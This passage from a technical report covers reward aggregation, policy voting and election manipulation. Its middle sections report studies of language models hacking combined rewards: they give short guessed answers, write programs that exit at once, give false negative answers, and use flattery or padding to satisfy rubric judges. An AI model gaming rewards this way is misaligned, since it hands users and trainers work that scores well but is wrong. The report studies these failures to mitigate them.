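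The right weights alone do not guarantee the right policy. In the example with three actions, both weights are 1/2, so the actions are worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A learner that always takes a highest-valued action may choose the first one every time, and then its second reward is 0. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for randomness. With a bonus of strength α, the learner takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), or about 49.8% for α = 0.1.

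In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Their worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of a response's five scores as its reward, which is meant to stop a policy from exploiting a response that only some of the models overrate.

Taking the minimum of the models' average scores would not stop a policy from exploiting errors in individual reward models. Suppose two reward models give three responses the scores (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The first two responses are worthless, and each gets its 3 from an error in one model, while the third is worth 1. A policy that alternates between the first two averages 1.5 under each model, so its minimum of averages is 1.5, which beats the third response's 1. Taking the minimum for each response before averaging gives the alternating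 policy 0 and the third response 1.

In this example, the minimum that is easier to maximise is also easier to game, because a policy can alternate between exploits. The averaging makes more sense in MaxMin-RLHF, where the reward models represent different people and a group's gains on some responses can make up for its losses on others. Neither form of the minimum catches a response that every model overrates, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even diverse ensembles share some errors of this kind.

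Coste and colleagues also test a less severe rule, which subtracts a constant λ times the variance of the scores from their average. With λ = 0.5, the scores (3, 0) yield 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.25 = 0.375, still less than the honest response's 1. This rule also penalises each response separately, so a policy cannot escape the penalty by alternating between responses.

### Decision processes with several rewards

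When an agent takes several actions in a row, its average rewards are no longer linear in its action probabilities. Suppose it earns one point only if it chooses "continue" in two successive states. If it continues with probability p in each state, it earns p² on average. To restore linearity, theorists describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

They usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The state-action occupancy d(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. (In some versions, later steps count for less.) The average reward from component i is then

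Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A table of numbers d(s, a) describes a possible policy exactly when the numbers are non-negative, add up to 1, and balance in every state, so that the agent enters each state as often as it is there. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancies form a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions.

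Every point in the polytope corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b), where b runs over the actions in s. In the example with two states, averaging the occupancies of an agent that always continues and one that stops immediately gives a policy that continues half the time in the first state and always in the second. This policy earns 1/2, midway between the 1 and 0 that the two agents earn, whereas continuing with probability 1/2 in both states earns only 1/4.

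The minimum of averages is concave on the polytope, so a linear program can maximise it if the states and actions are few enough to list. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) studied the case where later rewards count for less. They proved that a policy can reach any achievable combination of average rewards without remembering past states, but it may need to randomise. A linear program can check in polynomial time whether a given combination is achievable.

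The same problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, even with two rewards. The proof uses Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The agent passes through one state for each number and decides which reward gets that number. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, the total is 14, but no deterministic policy can give each reward 7. The best one gives them 6 and 8. A randomised policy can always give 6 to the first reward and 5 to the second, and give 3 to the first with probability 1/3 and to the second otherwise. Both rewards then average 7. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) extends hardness results for such deterministic policies and gives a mixed integer program for finding them, in which only some of the variables must be whole numbers.

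This hardness matters for devices that cannot randomise, such as some circuits. It matters less for a language model that always gives the same response to a prompt, because its average scores usually cover many prompts. With N prompts and K components, the linear program for the minimum of averages has N + K main constraints, one for each prompt's probabilities and one for each component. It therefore has an optimal solution with at most N + K − 1 positive response probabilities, since s takes up one of the constraints. Each prompt needs at least one positive probability, so at most K − 1 prompts need a random choice between responses.

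With 10,000 prompts and five components, at most four prompts need randomisation. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the prompts count equally, fixing one response for each of those four prompts changes each average by at most 0.0004. So a deterministic model can fail on correctness for some prompts and on brevity for others, and still come very close to the best minimum of averages. This calculation, like those on committee lotteries, is original analysis.

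*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) limits how much randomness is needed in a much wider class of problems. If every policy has finite average rewards, the agent can achieve any possible combination of K averages by choosing at random among at most K + 1 deterministic policies at the start and then sticking to its choice. In the paper's example, a commuter wants to reach work within 40 minutes with a probability above 90% and to take less than 27 minutes on average. A strike may delay the train, and no deterministic plan meets both conditions. The commuter can meet them by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and switching to a bicycle after two attempts.

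A problem can be computationally easy even when each run is judged separately. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) describes a file server that gives 20% of its users a speed of 2,000 kB per second and the other 80% only 20 kB per second. The average is 416 kB per second, but individual users care more about their own chance of a fast connection. Brázdil and colleagues show that polynomial-time algorithms can decide which averages are achievable and with what probability a single run can keep all its long-run averages above given thresholds. A run that never ends, unlike a customer-service reply with room for two elements, can switch between behaviours and balance its rewards along the way.

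*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines both kinds of requirement in a single linear program. For example, a download service could promise a high average speed and also guarantee a minimum speed to 95% of connections.

### Reward functions as voters over policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats the choice of a policy as an election. Each voter has a reward function, and the candidates are all the policies in the occupancy polytope. One reason to vote instead of adding up rewards is that the result of adding depends on the rewards' scales, so doubling one voter's reward function can change the result even though that voter still ranks all policies in the same order.

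There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues use volume to measure how highly a voter ranks a policy. Under α-approval, a voter approves a policy if its reward is at least as high as that of a fraction α of the polytope. With α = 0.9, for instance, voters approve only policies in their top tenth. The policy with the most approvals wins.

For α up to 1/e, or about 0.37, there is always a policy that every voter approves, such as the polytope's centre of mass. An algorithm that can compute the volumes can also find the largest α for which such a policy exists, by trying different values and solving a linear program for each.

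Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard for every α above 7/8, even if all rewards are 0 or 1. The reduction starts from MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each clause has two terms, such as "X or not-Y". It translates the parts as follows:

- each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false";
- every action leads to a random state, so choices in one state do not affect how often the agent visits the others;
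- each clause becomes three voters, one for each way of making the clause true.

For the clause "X or not-Y", one voter wants X true and Y false, another wants both true, and the third wants both false. Apart from a common scaling factor, a voter's reward is the sum of the probabilities that the policy takes the two actions they want, so it lies between 0 and 2. This sum is 3/2 or less on 7/8 of the polytope. If α is above 7/8, a voter therefore approves only if the sum exceeds 3/2. That requires both probabilities to be above 1/2, so at most one of the three voters can approve. Setting each variable to its more likely value satisfies every clause that has an approving voter, so the maximum number of approvals equals the maximum number of satisfied clauses.

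Randomising does not help because approval is all or nothing. One policy gives voter A 2 and voter B 1, and another gives A 1 and B 2. Each policy gets one approval. An equal mixture of the two gives each voter 3/2, which is just below the threshold for approval, so it gets none.

When α = 1, voters approve only their favourite policies, and even roughly approximating the maximum number of approvals is hard. The proof turns each link in a network into a state where the policy chooses one end of the link, and each point into a voter who wants to be chosen at all its links. Two voters can both approve only if no link connects them, so maximising approvals means finding the largest set of unlinked points. If four points are all linked to one another, only one voter can approve. But flipping a coin at every link gives each voter half of their maximum reward on average, and no policy gives all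 four more than half.

This reverses the committee elections, where a coalition had difficulty satisfying everyone. In the polytope, maximising the worst-off voter's average reward is easy, but choosing which voters to satisfy when a policy cannot satisfy them all is hard. The trainer has to solve this problem even if every voter reports its reward function honestly. As with PAV and CC, the hardness does not show that a dishonest voter would have trouble finding a useful lie.

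In practice, Alamdari and colleagues find the winner with a mixed integer program that has one yes-or-no variable for each voter. They tested several rules in a simulation where an agent monitors five warehouses. With 243 states, six actions and ten voters, each rule took less than ten minutes to compute, although estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours. They write that problems with more than thousands of voters, states or actions will require better algorithms.

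Some voters in the simulation had much larger penalties than others. Maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one voter, and maximising the lowest reward also gave unequal results when the rewards were compared on a common scale. With five voters who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same, was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for the minimum and 0.08 for α-approval with α = 0.9. A training signal that takes the minimum of reward components with different scales can have the same problem, because the component with the largest penalties may nearly always be the lowest.

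Alamdari and colleagues expect that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any reasonable rule of this kind, but they have not proved it. They think manipulation would be difficult if the trainer infers the reward functions from people's behaviour, because a dishonest person would have to act so that the trainer infers a false reward function that also produces a policy the person prefers. The difficulty comes from how indirectly a person's actions affect the final policy, and no hardness proof supports it.

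## How trained models exploit combined rewards

A policy can game a combined reward without finding a clever lie, by learning to satisfy the easiest component and neglect the rest. Two papers from autumn 2026 both document this failure in language models, even when every component rewards something the designers want.

Li and colleagues call the failure multi-reward hacking. Let J_f(π) be the average combined reward of a policy π, and J\*(π) its average true reward. Multi-reward hacking occurs if, for every policy π_f that maximises the combined reward, there is another policy π with

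J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J\*(π_f) < J\*(π).

This is stricter than the hackable pair of Skalse and colleagues, because one of the two policies must be one that training aims for.

### Why a sum favours the easier reward

Li and colleagues analyse a model with two binary rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses between a shortcut, a genuine attempt at the task and a third action that never earns either reward. The compatibility η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that an attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both.

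| | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Genuine attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

If training adds the rewards, the shortcut earns 2η + (1 − η) on average and the attempt earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The shortcut's lead is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ),

which is the probability that an attempt earns nothing. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut averages 1.10 and the attempt 1.01. The attempt solves the task 91% of the time and the shortcut only 10%, but the shortcut never misses the auxiliary reward.

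The same holds for any symmetric rule (one that treats the components alike), provided that one success earns more than none and a further success never lowers the reward. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of responses, but this does not help the attempt, because raising a response's reward never lowers its standardised score if the other responses in the group stay the same.

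The shortcut's takeover can be slow and hard to anticipate. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% worthless actions. Attempts become more common at first because they are frequent and much better than the worthless actions. The shortcut's share then grows, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. The theorem applies to averaged updates in this three-action model, not to the training of a neural network.

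Whether the outcome counts as hacking depends on what the designers want. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the attempt is worth 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19, so training on the sum favors a much worse action. If the designers value both equally, the shortcut is the better action and choosing it is not hacking. In general, the attempt is better under the true reward when ρ times the primary weight exceeds the auxiliary weight.

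### What a minimum changes

The minimum of the two rewards is 1 only if a response earns both. The shortcut and the attempt each earn both with probability η, so both average 0.10 in the example. The theorem does not apply, because earning one reward now scores the same as earning neither. Training no longer favours the shortcut, but it no longer favours the primary task either, since a correct long answer gets the same 0 as a wrong long one.

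Li and colleagues show that when two actions have the same chances of each reward, GRPO's average update strengthens whichever is more common at the start. Their proof also applies to the minimum if η is above 0. A policy that begins with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts therefore ends up always attempting the task, and one that begins with those shares reversed ends up always taking the shortcut. If η is 0, every response gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing.

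This application to the minimum is original analysis. Any protection comes from changed incentives, not from computational hardness, since finding the best of three actions is trivial under either rule.

### Collapse in language models

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The primary reward was a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passed its tests. They paired it with one of four auxiliary rewards:

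- for mathematics, a response of fewer than 200 tokens (other limits applied to some models);
- for mathematics, a negative final answer, which imitates a faulty grader and is right for only about 5% of problems;
- for programs, a running time below 60 milliseconds;
- for programs, a running time below 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's mathematics results. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four responses is correct. The gated reward is Li and colleagues' proposed remedy.

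| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: correct and short | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 | 0.039 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 | 1.000 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 | 0.041 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.761 |
| Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.041 |

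With the brevity reward, a model trained on the sum of the rewards wrote a nine-token template containing a guessed number. Three more elaborate methods also produced nine-token responses: adjusting the auxiliary weight to keep brevity at a target rate, standardising each reward separately, and scoring responses by their distance from the best available trade-offs.

Training on the minimum of the two rewards also failed, but for a different reason. The average minimum per response equals the share of responses that are both correct and short. This share was 0.205 for the model trained on the minimum and 0.332 for the model trained on the gated reward, so training on the minimum failed to find a policy with a higher average minimum. This is probably because guessing earned reward sooner. The original model gave a correct and short response only 0.3% of the time, whereas a bare guess was right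 about 20% of the time. In the three-action model, however, the shortcut and the attempt are equally likely to earn both rewards.

Under the sum, the shortcut scored higher, with the guessing model averaging 1.21 points per response and the gated model 1.14. The shortcut was easy to find under both rules, so neither case resembles the protection that hardness is meant to give an election. Under the minimum, training failed to find the better policy.

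The minimum also did badly with the negative-answer reward. No response can earn both rewards on the 95% of problems whose correct answer is not negative, so the minimum is always 0 on these problems and the model learns nothing from them. Qwen3-1.7B stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 for training on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B learned to give negative answers to three quarters of the problems, which did not lower its reward on those where every answer scores 0.

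Larger models also exploited combined rewards. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for correctness alone. In programming, the 3-millisecond reward led Qwen3-4B to write programs that exit immediately, and pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.108. The damage was milder in some cases. When a brevity reward was added to correctness, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy fluctuated and ended at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

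### Why a small weight may not help

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight may not prevent exploitation, because GRPO's standardisation can cancel the weight. Suppose a group consists of eight wrong responses, two of them short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short responses get 0.1 and the others 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so each short response gets a standardised score of 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, the rewards, average and standard deviation are all five times as large, so the standardised score is still 1.73.

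The weight therefore matters only in groups where some response is correct, and such groups are rare on hard problems. With the negative-answer reward, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led Qwen3-1.7B to answer almost every problem with a negative number, though this took longer with smaller weights. For Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 was safe with the negative-answer reward but not with the brevity reward, so a developer cannot rely on a weight that worked with another model or reward.

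### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, designates one component as the anchor and ignores the others unless a response satisfies it. With one auxiliary reward R_A, an anchor R_P and a constant λ > 0, the gated reward is

R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the gated reward gives 1 to a correct short response, 1/2 to a correct long one, and 0 to any wrong one. In the earlier example, the shortcut averages 0.10 and the genuine attempt 0.505. Taking the minimum would also give a wrong short answer 0, but it would give no partial credit for a correct long one. Li and colleagues prove that under the gated reward, GRPO's average update drives the policy to the genuine attempt from any starting point, as long as ρ > 0 and η < 1.

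On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, pass@4 was 0.581 with the gated reward and 0.220 with the sum. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gated reward made responses 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points. When the researchers combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, accuracy was 45% with the gated reward and 2% with the sum. Randomly leaving out the auxiliary rewards, a method adapted from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), also gave 2%.

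The gate needs a trustworthy anchor, and Li and colleagues choose one without being told which reward component matters most. They train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps, then select the component whose copy has moved least from the original. They measure this movement by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per token. To estimate it, they generate responses with the copy, take the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability under the copy to its probability under the original model, and average over tokens.

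The method is based on the idea that learning to solve problems mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows, while exploiting a reward often creates behaviour it almost never showed before. For Qwen3-1.7B, the divergence was 4.25 after training on negative answers, 3.47 after training on brevity and at most 0.29 after training on correctness. The method selected correctness in every setting. With the divergence measured on the original model's responses instead, it would have selected brevity for Qwen3-4B, because those responses rarely include the new behaviour.

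A small divergence does not prove that a component is trustworthy. In the three-action model, the divergence depends only on how rare the winning action was initially, so a component would look safe if it had a shortcut that the original model already used often. The method also assumes that a single component deserves priority, which is plausible for correctness in mathematics but less so for a general assistant.

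### Weights that change during training

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse with three rewards for mathematics: accuracy, format and length. The format reward requires a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward stays at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000.

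With equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their combined maximum of 2. The typical response had become short, well formatted and wrong. The length reward did not require responses that short, but a model that guesses quickly can reliably close both blocks before the limit. Once correct responses became rare, few groups contained a correct response to compare the others with, which made recovery difficult.

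Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. A component gets more weight if

- its average is below that of the other components;
- its scores vary a lot relative to their average;
- it has stopped improving or is getting worse.

The method multiplies these three signals for each component and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 and the format and length rewards average 0.94 each, roughly as in the collapsed run. With the paper's default settings, the first signal alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others 0.2 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length would then get a total reward of 0.4 instead of 2.

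The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, show how misleading a combined score can be:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics, yet that model has the highest average score. An evaluation that averages the criteria therefore has the same flaw as the training reward. Ranking models by the lowest of their three scores puts the one trained with adaptive weights first, but it still places the fixed-weight model above the untrained one, which is better at mathematics and worse at formatting. Neither method accounts for accuracy mattering more than format.

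The training algorithm matters as well as the weights. With the same fixed weights, accuracy was 37.53 under GRPO, 52.54 under a variant that standardises each reward separately, and 54.34 under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares rewards with a learned estimate of their expected value. Adaptive weights raised all three figures to between 57 and 61. These figures mostly come from single runs. Standardising each reward separately did not prevent the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their 200-token limit conflicts with careful reasoning more directly than a 2,800-token limit does.

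Adaptive weights do not require a designated anchor, but they still give some reward for a wrong answer in the right format. The cancellation described above also applies to them, because raising the weight on accuracy changes nothing in a group with no correct response, so they have to take effect before correct responses become too rare.

Yuan and colleagues saw much less imbalance when the components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by the same reward model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.92 with fixed weights and 79.50 with adaptive weights. These scores tend to rise together, so a policy gains little by trading one for another, but scores that rise together can also share the same errors.

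### Several reward models for the same goal

Developers often combine reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing, as Coste and colleagues did, hoping that the models will make different errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when the reward models already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in their fine-tuning, but all the models still shared some errors.

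Such shared errors pass straight through both a mean and a minimum. Write the score that reward model i gives a response as

rᵢ = q + s + eᵢ,

where q is the response's true quality, s is the error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. Then

- the mean of the scores is q + s + the mean of the eᵢ;
- the minimum of the scores is q + s + the smallest eᵢ.

The shared error s appears in full in both the mean and the minimum. The variance of the scores does not depend on s, so Coste and colleagues' variance penalty cannot correct for it either. Suppose an honest response is worth 2 and every model scores it 2, while a flattering but empty response is worth 0 and every model scores it 3. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score all rank the empty response higher.

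*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that an error the models share cannot be detected from their scores alone. If an answer has true quality q and the models share an error s, their scores are exactly the same as if the true quality were q + s and the models shared no error. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

The models' own errors do shrink when a developer averages them, but correlation limits the gain. If each of J reward models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is c, the variance of the mean's error is

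σ² · (1/J + c · (J − 1)/J).

If each model's error has variance σ² = 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation c = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.5. When a developer generates K responses and picks the one with the highest mean score, that score can overstate the response's quality by up to √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. This bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For 32 responses, it is 2.6 with a single model, 2.0 with these five models and 1.2 with five uncorrelated ones. The bound rises with K because a larger set of responses is more likely to include one that the ensemble overrates.

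*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. If the reward models are independent draws from the same training process, a policy trained on their mean approaches the policy trained on that process's average reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. A large ensemble therefore solves the problem if the average reward is correct, but otherwise reproduces its bias more precisely.

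Strong optimisation magnifies errors that the reward signals share. Training usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the combined reward. If every signal is too high by 1 for a response, that error makes the response about 7 times as likely, relative to the others, when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

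### How much do AI judges' errors overlap?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven families overlap. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By this measure, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

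A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Taking the minimum of yes-or-no verdicts requires unanimity, which would not have removed the shared errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another version of a model already on the panel.

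These tests used fixed items, whereas a policy in training generates its own responses and can move towards the ones that all the judges overrate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of several evaluators at first improved at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising, as also happened when the model evaluated itself. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

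*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared the mean and the minimum directly and found little difference. Five judges scored 32 responses to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and each rule was used to select one response per problem. The selected response was correct for 10.8% of the problems with the minimum and 10.0% with the mean, a difference well within the margin of error. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct response. Five judges did slightly better than one on average, and their scores were less inflated. The small model that wrote the responses answered correctly in only 3% of attempts, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

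### Checklists as rewards

Rubric-based training combines many more components. For each prompt, a rubric lists criteria such as "mentions the main side effect", a language model judges whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If one model judges all the criteria, its weaknesses can affect every component. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the known exploits.

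Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three more capable models from different companies. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

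| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that a response only implied, and mistook a related topic for the specific point required. Adding the weaker judge to the stronger one would therefore do little to catch the stronger judge's remaining errors.

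Better judging also cannot fix what a rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy covered more of the listed points, but its responses became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward including certain content. If no criterion penalises false statements, a response that contains one can still meet every criterion and get full marks, whether the reward is the sum of the criteria or their minimum.

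## Does worst-case hardness stop manipulators in practice?

The models in the training experiments mostly found easy shortcuts, so they never had to solve a hard problem. A similar objection applies to elections, because those that are hard to manipulate may be rare. Most research on how often they occur covers ranked ballots with a single winner, so it does not apply directly to committees or combined rewards.

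### The case for the barrier

The hardness proofs assume that manipulators see every other ballot and coordinate perfectly, which real manipulators can rarely do. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (2016), Conitzer and Walsh give the usual argument that a problem that is NP-hard with complete information stays hard when manipulators have only probabilities for the other ballots, because complete information is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

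Manipulation can be harder to compute for a coalition than for one voter. A lone voter can quickly find the best ballot under Borda, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters acting together. The same is true under maximin and some versions of Copeland.

Single transferable vote (STV) is widely used, and manipulating it is NP-hard even for one voter. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice. When it elects one winner, as in Ireland's presidential elections, it is also called instant runoff. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) describes an older comparison in which STV was much harder to manipulate than plurality or Borda on four measures, including the size of the coalition needed.

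Faliszewski and Procaccia concede in a note that the argument from missing information has a gap. A manipulator with incomplete information may settle for a ballot that improves the odds of electing a favourite, rather than one that guarantees it, and the hardness proofs do not cover that weaker goal.

### Most sampled elections are easy

Walsh generated STV elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters, then ran an exact search in each for a ballot that would elect a randomly chosen candidate. The search either found such a ballot or proved that none existed. The known worst-case bound for such a search grows by a factor of 1.62 with each candidate, reaching more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. When the voters ranked candidates at random, the measured work grew by a factor of only about 1.008 with each candidate. At the largest size, the search took three minutes on average on an ordinary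 desktop computer of the time.

Real ballots gave similar results. Walsh resampled the votes of ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and the votes of a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. Almost all of the millions of elections were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation. The search was slowest in elections with many candidates and many voters, but a single ballot hardly ever changes the winner of such elections.

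Hard elections do exist, for example under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. If votes have different weights, coalitional manipulation is NP-hard with only three candidates. Suppose an honest voter with weight 13 vetoes a, and three manipulators want a to win. They must give each of the two rivals, b and c, more than 13 vetoes. Manipulators with weights 6, 8 and 14 can do this, because the first two can veto b and the third can veto c. Manipulators with weights 6, 10 and 12 have the same total but cannot split it evenly, so a loses. With many manipulators, finding an even split is the NP-hard problem Partition.

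Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, found hard cases under the veto rule when the votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung", meaning that it depended on an exact balance. Adding a single voter whose ballot was unrelated to the others made them easy again, probably because it upset the balance. The hard elections for egalitarian coalitions under ℓ-Bloc are just as delicate, with every contested candidate having exactly the same score.

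### When an easy method must usually work

Experiments on STV and veto leave open whether some other rule is hard to manipulate in most elections. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), proved that this is impossible under three conditions:

- A fast algorithm can compute the winner.
- Most elections that the manipulators can influence are weakly monotone. This means that, for any two candidates c₁ and c₂, if the manipulators can elect c₂ at all, then c₁ loses when they all rank c₂ first and c₁ last.
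- In most of these elections, the manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates.

More precisely, if a share p of the elections satisfies both the second and third conditions, then in at least that share, one fast algorithm finds every candidate the manipulators can elect and ballots that elect each one. This holds for any probability distribution over elections.

The algorithm is simple:

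1. Give the manipulators arbitrary ballots and compute the winner, c₁.
2. For each other candidate c₂, compute the winner when all manipulators rank c₂ first and c₁ last.
3. Stop as soon as someone other than c₁ wins.

If only two candidates can win, the algorithm always finds the second one. When it tries that candidate as c₂, weak monotonicity ensures that c₁ loses, so c₂ wins. With 100 candidates, the manipulators run the voting rule at most 100 times.

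The third condition is the most debatable. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that the gaps between candidates' scores tend to widen as the electorate grows, so a small coalition will seldom be able to choose among three possible winners. They tested this on batches of 1,000 manipulable elections, with voters whose rankings were noisy copies of one correct ranking. With three candidates, the share of elections that met the condition approached 100% for every common rule as the number of honest voters rose. It still exceeded 70% when the rankings were completely random. With five candidates, only STV fell clearly short, and the method used for STV probably underestimated its share.

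The proof does not extend to three possible winners, because the manipulators may then have to cast different ballots, as in the veto example. It also does not cover PAV, CC or MAV, whose winners are NP-hard to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that this hardness offers much protection. An organiser needs software that computes the winner reasonably fast in practice, and manipulators can run the same software.

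Committee elections also fall outside the theorem because, if each possible committee counts as one outcome, a coalition can often choose among far more than two outcomes. In the AV election with two seats and four numbered candidates, for example, the six manipulators could elect any of six pairs.

A rough calculation made for this report suggests that a small coalition in a large AV election would rarely face such a wide choice. Suppose 10,000 honest voters each approve any given candidate with probability 1/2, and 100 candidates compete for 50 seats. The candidates' scores then have a standard deviation of 50. Five manipulators can add at most five approvals to a score, so they can affect only the candidates within five approvals of the cut-off, about eight in all. If four of those eight win seats, the coalition has 70 committees to compare. In the hard elections from Yang's proof, by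 contrast, the manipulators can far outnumber the honest voters.

### Large electorates and random ballots

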